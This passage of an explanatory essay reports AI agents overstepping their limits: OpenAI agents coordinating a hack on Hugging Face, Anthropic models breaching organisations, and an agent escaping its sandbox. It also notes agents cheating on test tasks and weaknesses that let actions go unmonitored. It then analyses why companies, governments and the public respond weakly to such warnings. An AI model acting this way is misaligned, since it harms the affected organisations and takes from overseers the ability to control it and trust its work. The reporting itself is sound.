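METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports METR's estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

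OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating but believed the scoring system would reject it. They kept going for days to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the scoring system didn't include, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

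Some agents refused to take part, and a few wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

The damage seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently related to such tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. But Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

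OpenAI had safeguards that might have prevented the attack but hadn't applied them to these tests, partly because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without restrictions. In a later experiment, adding the software and instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This may make the monitors look more effective than they are, because OpenAI improved them after the attack to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it.

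### What did OpenAI stop, and what did it cost?

OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work restart piece by piece (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The company also paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

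On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that this run was still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to selected customers, Agence France-Presse reported.

OpenAI said it paused because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. So we can't tell how long it would have paused for the attack alone.

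OpenAI said that the new security work had come at great cost and delayed research, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that for every $100 of computing it spends on running the monitored models, it spends roughly another $20 on monitoring them. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

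The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team behind that framework and given its work to existing teams. OpenAI told TNW, a technology news site, that it had not disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the incidents dated back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had also produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

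Judging by the timing, Anthropic may have checked its own records after hearing about OpenAI's trouble, as the homeowner might have his wiring inspected after hearing about his friend's socket. But the dates alone don't prove this.

Anthropic's response also disrupted its own work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it described stopping its external cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Within two weeks of that post, it had found another case of a model entering outside systems without permission. Muncaster (2026) counts this as the fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

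Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it removed the pledge, and the new policy does not commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change came before the breaches, so it wasn't a response to them, but it meant that Anthropic paused in the summer by choice and that the old pledge no longer bound it to do so again.

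Some incidents happened during tests run by other organisations. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported on 5 August that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had both taken unauthorised actions in security evaluations. OpenAI described two cases involving its own models. In one, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. In the other, the testing company Irregular had meant to keep the models offline but had set up the environment incorrectly.

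### The September escape

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

No court has tested that claim. If it is accurate and the alert was of the most serious kind, the run continued for about four times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows.

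OpenAI then paused more of its work than it had in the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a trained model, so the pause covered much of the company's internal use of those models as well as their development.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the explanation that the company published on 23 October. For those three weeks, anyone relying on public statements could have thought the work was still on hold.

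During the pause, OpenAI had groups of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these before it resumed training. It found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new environments as offline, with several layers of defence to keep them isolated.

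This was a more substantial response than patching one service in July, but OpenAI was mostly checking its own work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

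OpenAI also shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This may be the clearest case of a company accepting a commercial cost because of a danger it had found before release. In November, Inc. Russia (2026) described reports of a delay to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had not confirmed that the delay was related to the incidents.

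### How many other incidents were there?

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents when the state sued in November. The state doesn't claim that all of these incidents were successful attacks.

Other counts are higher because they measure different things. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a single incident can affect many organisations. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI has been searching its records since July, so some of the growth in these numbers comes from more thorough searching. As with pilots' reports of near misses, a larger count doesn't necessarily mean the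 danger has grown.

California's complaint against OpenAI lists alleged incidents at Australian government websites, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Unauthorised access to health records would itself be a harm, even if nobody misused them. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

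The known remedy for many of these incidents is a notice to the affected organisation. According to the state, most were not public before the lawsuit, and some exposed employees' personal data.

Meta and Anthropic have also found their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### When the warning comes from a colleague

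In an AI company, the closest equivalent to a friend's story is a warning from a colleague who works on the systems and has seen how they behave.

The largest such warning was a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to pace the development of AI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed it. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading AI companies. Her guess assumes that all the signatories work at those companies, and implies that the companies have roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total. Even if she was right, at least nine in ten employees had not signed, though some of them may have agreed with the petition.

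The petition did not get what it asked for. The nearest federal measure by mid-November was a voluntary agreement with the companies.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

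The companies have made some progress on the first step. In October, Anthropic announced it would give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI disclosed its pilot with METR and Redwood Research later that month, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. In November, OpenAI announced a programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

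These arrangements let outsiders see more, but they don't commit either company to moving more slowly. Amodei's other two steps depend on competitors and governments, and neither has produced an agreed limit on the pace of development.

After Wang's warning, OpenAI dismissed her and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI had begun looking for a leak after a September article about a design that made Astra's reasoning harder for people to see.

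OpenAI fired three employees who had raised concerns inside the company about designs that would make AI systems harder to understand or control. It said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out." The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but has not published details, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

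Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other warnings. In an open letter, the three researchers wrote that such abrupt terminations were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. If she is right, the new outside evaluators will learn less, because they need staff to tell them where to look.

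Other insiders have resigned. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who left OpenAI's safety and alignment work over the summer, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. People leave companies for many reasons, so a departure counts as a warning only if the person gives one.

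Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (TNW, 2026). OpenAI dissolved the team that month and disbanded its successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026.

### What governments did

American states first reacted in August, when a coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes the model as one the company had "released".

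California went further. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month, and sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, breaking the state's unfair competition law and obstructing his inquiries. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical report it had published and the organisations it had notified.

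The state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the order may matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

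The federal government has been less willing to restrict AI companies. In late September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally binding.

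One scare in November seems to have been a false alarm. After computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the Homeland Security Secretary told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though the Secretary himself was 98 percent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. A router installation had caused the aviation agency's failure, JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity.

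### Where things stood in mid-November 2026

| Event | Response | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Two-week pause in some training, more monitoring | Over seven weeks from first signs to disclosure | Training resumed, monitoring required |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Outside tests stopped, riskier training paused for weeks | At least three months from first breach to disclosure | Fourth case found, METR gaining inside access |
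| OpenAI agents allegedly access Australian government websites | OpenAI notifies affected organisations of unauthorised activity | Most notified cases not public before the lawsuit | Allegations untested in court |
| OpenAI agent escapes, 20 September | 11-day pause, offline training environments | Detected in minutes, allegedly stopped two hours later | Training resumed 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in tests | Planned October release shelved | Found before release | Reports of a delay to GPT-6.2 |
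| Insiders call for slower development | Outside evaluators admitted, voluntary federal accord | One to two months from Amodei's essay to the access programmes | No binding federal limit on pace |
| States question OpenAI, August | California investigates, then sues | About four months from attack to lawsuit | Case pending |

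## Do these biases explain the response to AI warnings?

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused and then carried on, and no government had set a binding limit on their pace. People respond weakly to warnings for several reasons, and not all of them are biases. The companies can look like a homeowner who unplugs a warm socket for a fortnight but leaves the old wires in the wall, even if bias doesn't explain their response.

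Suppose an executive at an AI company reads about another company's escaped agents and changes very little.

| Explanation | Why she carries on | What would change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | She underrates the danger because nothing terrible happened, or because the remedy is unwelcome or embarrassing | A more vivid account, a cheaper remedy or bolder colleagues, even with no new evidence |
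| Competitive incentives | She believes in the danger but expects a rival to carry on if she stops | A limit that also binds the rival |
| Organisational drift | Her company has survived such incidents before and now treats them as routine | An outsider with the power to stop the work |
| Reasonable disagreement | She has weighed the evidence and thinks the risk is too small to justify stopping | New evidence about the risk |

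She could fit more than one row, and her colleagues could fit different ones.

### Is everyone waiting for a fire alarm?

One well-known explanation for inaction on AI is embarrassment. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares people who ignore the risk to the students who sat in a smoke-filled room because nobody else was moving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

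Yudkowsky notes that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing alarm, yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when the alarm rings. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at the alarm. He concludes that they are afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too.

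He argued that no event would do this for AGI. MIRI, where he works, quotes his conclusion in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017): people who don't act without such an event will wait "until it's too late to help much, in the best case."

A simpler explanation may be that people obey fire alarms but hesitate when they see smoke because they have only practised responding to alarms. Schools drill children to leave the building when the alarm rings, and leaving takes a few minutes.

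Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that alarms cure the paralysis at all. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting among calm actors still didn't leave. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions. Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways, such as waking people up or giving them an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

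She agrees with Yudkowsky that people hide their fear to avoid embarrassment, but expects this to slow their response, not prevent it. She thinks concern usually builds as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. Scientists were worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in a 1976 report and before several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms after a few of them had raised the alarm, and other scientists objected until the end.

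Grace's examples are mostly dangers that people eventually took seriously, and she says she doesn't know all the details. Dangers that everyone was too embarrassed to mention would be missing from such a list. But the examples still show that an issue can get attention without any one event that convinces everybody.

### Will anyone recognise a warning shot?

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a limited, visible failure that might prompt action before a catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI expect one to prompt the action that arguments have not, but others think it would come too late or that people would misread it.

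*The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early alarms discredit later ones. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. According to the essay, the first alarm about AI always comes from the most easily alarmed person, and others rightly dismiss it because the technology isn't there yet. By the time the technology improves, they have learned to ignore that concern.

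Dismissing the later alarm would be a mistake even if everyone was right to dismiss the first. The homeowner should trust his friend less if her past warnings proved groundless, but a false alarm about one AI system is weak evidence about a more capable system, especially if a different person raises the new alarm. Still, research is mixed on whether false alarms about storms make people dismiss later ones, and the essay says this "always" happens but illustrates it with only a handful of cases. Fatigue from earlier alarms also can't explain the response of people who never heard them.

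Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the most advanced AI development. She raises a different worry in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), arguing that an incident rouses people only if they already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital machines and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest.

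Elmore argues that a warning shot has to give people information they already knew would confirm the danger, in a form they recognise quickly, and suggest what to do next. ChatGPT did this for her because she knew enough linguistics to be astonished that a computer could hold a conversation. Within months she had left her field to campaign. Her case fits her theory well, but millions of other people were also astonished by ChatGPT and responded by using it for everyday tasks such as homework.

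A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that whether an event counts as a "warning shot" depends on how people interpret it. Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, one person can say "that was close" and another "nothing happened, so the danger is overblown". These are the vulnerable and resilient readings from the hurricane experiments. Gwern adds that early attempts by AI systems to deceive or threaten people will probably look clumsy, even funny, which makes the reassuring reading easier.

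The July attack on Hugging Face was less ambiguous than the hospital deaths Elmore discusses, since OpenAI confirmed within ten days that its agents were responsible. Her argument may apply better to November's computer failures, when a cabinet member passed on a suspicion that superintelligence was involved. The failures turned out to have ordinary causes, so confusion can lead to false alarms as well as missed warnings.

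Some campaigners think that governments will act without a disaster. Job losses could create pressure to restrain AI, and petitions and smaller incidents can draw attention to the danger. Politicians also have a personal reason to care, because the worst AI disaster would kill them too. On this view, atomic weapons are an encouraging precedent, since governments grasped what a bomb could do before anyone had exploded one. But the American government responded by building the bomb, partly for fear that Germany would do so first, which suggests that leaders who recognise a danger early may race to build the dangerous technology themselves.

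### Did the July attack change anyone's mind?

Most people were already concerned about AI before the attack, which suggests that bias had not kept the public from taking AI risk seriously. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 percent of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found similar support two years later. After the attack, Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll about a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

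| Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters | 72% preferred slowing AI development |
| July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | 67% favoured a temporary pause, 16% opposed it |
| September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | 68% supported the bill, 25% opposed it |
| October 2026 | Adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The pollsters asked different groups different questions, so the table can't show a small change in either direction. A large shift in opinion after July would probably be visible, but none is. No published survey seems to have asked similar samples the same question just before and just after the attack.

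Surveys that repeat their questions show people becoming more negative about AI, but much of the change came too early for the attack to have caused it. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. By June, 73 percent were worried about the increased use of AI, compared with 68 percent in 2023, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of people angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The August survey came after the attack, but also after nearly two years of news about jobs, schools and data centres since the first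 survey.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. They report "a sizable persuasive effect" and say catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants. Most participants had not heard of the attack before the session, and many were horrified.

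This is weak evidence, because Engagious gives no figures for the effect and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The second script also dropped an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber and included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made it more persuasive. But if the effect is real, it counts against the idea that earlier alarms had led people to ignore later ones. It also suggests that many people had never heard of the July attack, rather than having dismissed it.

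Warnings that aren't tied to an incident may have less effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that well-publicised warnings of human extinction increased public engagement with AI risk.

### What happens when the remedy has a price?

People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. The poll question is like asking the homeowner whether he would prefer safer wiring without mentioning the $5,000 price.

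CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* shows how support for slowing AI development might weaken when people consider competition with China. In September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted development slowed but not stopped. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible only if China slows down too or is far enough behind, and the poll doesn't show which one people would give up first.

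Engagious found a hint of solution aversion among conservatives, who disliked "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring a way to shut AI down in a crisis. However, this could just reflect an ordinary distrust of bureaucracy that didn't affect what they believed about AI.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no clear difference. This gives little support to a strong political form of solution aversion. The paper's experiment varied the design of AI regulation but not the cost of a given safeguard. No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI, varied the cost of the remedy and measured whether their estimate of the danger changed.

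The polls can't rule out bias in people's beliefs about AI, but they make public disbelief a poor explanation for what governments did. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI to slow down, but no binding limit followed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, found that 73 percent of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, while about half expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards.

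### When everyone races toward a danger they believe in

Competition could explain why people who accept the danger carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two countries to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins the entire prize if the system is safe, but both countries suffer the disaster if it isn't.

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of a disaster to each country, and *π* the chance that the system is safe. In the simplest version,

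payoff from going first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

payoff from letting the rival go first = −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country subtracts one from the other. The advantage of going first is *πV* − *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 30, deploying costs 10 and the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe.

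| Cost of a disaster to each country | Payoff from going first | Payoff from letting the rival go first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

Each country therefore still prefers to go first even after a warning shot convinces both that a disaster would be ten times worse, although it expects to lose by doing so.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a country races for any prize worth more than 12.5, but would gain from deploying only if the prize were worth more than 37.5. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold for gaining rises to 262.5 while the threshold for racing stays at 12.5, so the region grows with the size of the loss. With the original numbers, a planner who counted both countries' losses would require a prize of 62.5 instead of 37.5.

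The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would wait, a country that also waits gets a payoff of zero instead of −20. It should then wait if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, because deploying would have a payoff of −6, but deploy if the loss would be only 50, because the payoff would be 4. So if each side might trust the other to stop, a warning shot that raised the perceived loss from 50 to 100 could make restraint possible. The business partners Ann and Ben had a similar problem, since facing bad news was the best choice for each of them only if the other faced it too.

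Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches this more hopeful result. In their model, both sides can keep to safe development when the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while the new model describes a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that a halt serves a country's own interest if losing control would be harmful enough. It cites the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the later network of government safety institutes, as evidence that governments increasingly recognize that harm. But signing a declaration and funding an institute are very small sacrifices compared with giving up a lead in AI.

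The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whichever country goes first. Tan's model allows safety to improve with time, but a country that holds back gains nothing from this, because its rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that a country thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Its advantage from going first rises from 14 to 24 if the loss from a disaster is 100, and to 114 if the loss is 1,000. A warning shot would then make it race harder. Tan notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified building advanced AI partly by the need to keep less careful or less trustworthy rivals from building it first.

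If a country thinks its rival is safer, a worse potential disaster instead makes going first less attractive. With the two probabilities swapped, going first is worth only 1 more than letting the rival go first if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 89 less if it would mean a loss of 1,000. Few leaders seem to think their rivals are safer.

Finally, Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. In the milder case, if the winner had to give the rival 40 percent of the prize, each country would wait until the prize was worth 62.5, as the planner would. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to matter only if it leads governments to share the prize or to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for it.

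The summer's events fit the model loosely. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump opposed slowing down partly because he feared China would gain an advantage, which is the reasoning Tan describes. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, but a company can pause for a few weeks without giving up a race. The model also treats AGI as a single prize, while the companies sell a series of products to customers who can switch to a rival. An attack that leads to lawsuits and lost customers hurts the company responsible more than its rivals, so that part of the danger doesn't cancel out.

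It is also hard to know whether people who cite competition are really motivated by it. Someone who dislikes regulation can use "China would do it anyway" as a respectable excuse, just as a homeowner who doesn't want to pay the bill can use "she always exaggerates."

### Have AI companies drifted?

Barkett and colleagues draw four causes of drift from past disasters and look for each one in AI companies. The explanation they offer doesn't require a race between countries or a reluctance to face facts.

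One organisational problem is pressure to produce, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. A second is treating past success as proof of safety. Each AI model released without a catastrophe may make it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. A third is that large organisations keep information from the people who need it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had spent years handling small faults with informal fixes that they didn't report systematically, and were unprepared when several faults occurred together. A fourth is weak outside oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the regulator, and AI companies similarly write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests.

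OpenAI's conduct before the July attack fits this account well, because the company restarted its tests while the leaders in charge did not know what staff had noticed in May.

Drift may explain why the first warning signs went unheeded, but it fits OpenAI's conduct less well once the public was watching. A company that had come to accept escapes should have reacted less to each new one. Yet OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, when one agent contacted an outside chatbot, than it had after hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

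Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with past disasters but don't measure drift in any AI company. For example, they don't count how many safety objections managers overruled or check whether that number has risen. They also argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a company that ignores its safety rules and one that follows them can both look like evidence for it.

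Drift is also hard to identify because AI companies can change the standards they would be drifting from. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it may have been becoming less cautious to keep up with competitors, or it may have decided after careful thought that pausing while others continued would achieve little. An observer who knows only that the pledge was dropped can't tell which.

### Could people just disagree about the risk?

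Two officials can take the same warning equally seriously and still reach different decisions. Suppose both would accept an expensive slowdown if the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were above 1 percent. Before July, one puts the risk at 0.1 percent and the other at 0.8 percent. After the Hugging Face attack, both double their estimates, to 0.2 and 1.6 percent, but only the second official now supports the slowdown.

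Either of them would be hard to prove wrong. In the two-step model from the homeowner's case, the attack is strong evidence about *r*, the rate at which agents escape and do damage. It is much weaker evidence about *q*, the chance that such an escape becomes a catastrophe. Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers have no agreed model for calculating *q*, so people's guesses vary widely.

As with the familiar kitchen hazard, an official who had expected agents to escape sooner or later has little reason to change her estimate.

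Some common reasons for inaction don't depend on the size of the risk, and these are easier to criticise. One is that AGI is too far away to worry about yet. Yudkowsky borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers saw a spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start preparing today. Anyone who thinks it is too early to prepare should be able to say when to start and what to do then. Otherwise they are probably procrastinating, like the man who keeps meaning to call an electrician.

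Also, not everyone who works on AI thinks the risk is low. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world. People who hold that view and keep working on AI must have another reason, such as the belief that stopping would achieve nothing because others would continue.

### Which status quo?

Status quo bias doesn't clearly explain why companies and governments mostly continued as before, because the status quo can be described in two ways. Companies were already building more powerful AI, and a long pause would have changed that. The world also had no AI that humans couldn't control, and refusing to build it would keep things that way.

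The bias can therefore push in either direction. People attached to the present course of development may dismiss warnings too easily, while people attached to the world as it was before powerful AI may be alarmed too easily, because any such system would be a large and unfamiliar change. Sceptics of AI risk can accuse campaigners of this bias as readily as campaigners can accuse them.

The October poll by the Associated Press and NORC shows that the label "status quo bias" explains little about people's views on the pace of AI. In the poll, 64 percent said "too fast" and 27 percent said "about right". If people simply favoured the current pace, "about right" should have been the most popular answer. Those who said "too fast" may have overcome their status quo bias, or they may have been showing it by wishing that AI would not change their lives.

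Someone who opposes slowing AI down passes the reversal test if he wants it to go faster, though his view may be wrong for other reasons. If he thinks going faster would also be worse, he has to explain why the present pace is about right. That pace depends largely on the supply of chips, money and engineers, and nobody chose it for its safety, so it would be a coincidence if it were the best pace for society. He could answer that any change would disrupt companies that had planned around the present pace, but that is a better argument for slowing down gradually than for not slowing down at all.

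Someone who opposes building AI more powerful than today's, but would also refuse to go back to weaker systems, has to explain why today's are about as powerful as AI should ever be. She could reasonably answer that people have had time to learn what existing systems do, while a much more powerful one might cause irreversible harm. She could add that waiting leaves the choice open, since people can build a system later but may be unable to get rid of it once it exists. The strength of these answers depends on the evidence about how likely such harm is and what people would lose by waiting.

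Swapping the starting point gives a stricter test of both. Imagine that every country had verifiably stopped building more powerful AI two years ago, and that people now had to vote on whether to restart with today's safeguards and evidence. An official who rejects a pause today because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous might reject a restart in that world because nobody has proved that it is safe. He would then be favouring whichever policy was already in place, unless the cost of stopping, such as idle data centres and lost jobs, explains the difference. A campaigner who would vote against development in both worlds and an executive who would vote for it in both are each consistent, but at least one of them is still wrong about AI.

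### Telling the explanations apart

The test suggested for the homeowner could also separate bias from reasonable disagreement about AI. Everyone would read the same account of the July attack, but half would be told that the remedy was a cheap inspection scheme and half that it was a two-year pause costing every household $1,000. If the second group forecast fewer similar attacks than the first, even when paid for accuracy, the price would be distorting their beliefs.

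To test for embarrassment, researchers could compare what AI company employees say in private with what they will sign. Most employees at the leading companies had not signed the petition to pace AI development. If half of them supported it in an anonymous survey, something other than disagreement would be keeping those supporters from signing. After the dismissals at OpenAI, however, that could well be fear of losing their jobs rather than fear of looking foolish.

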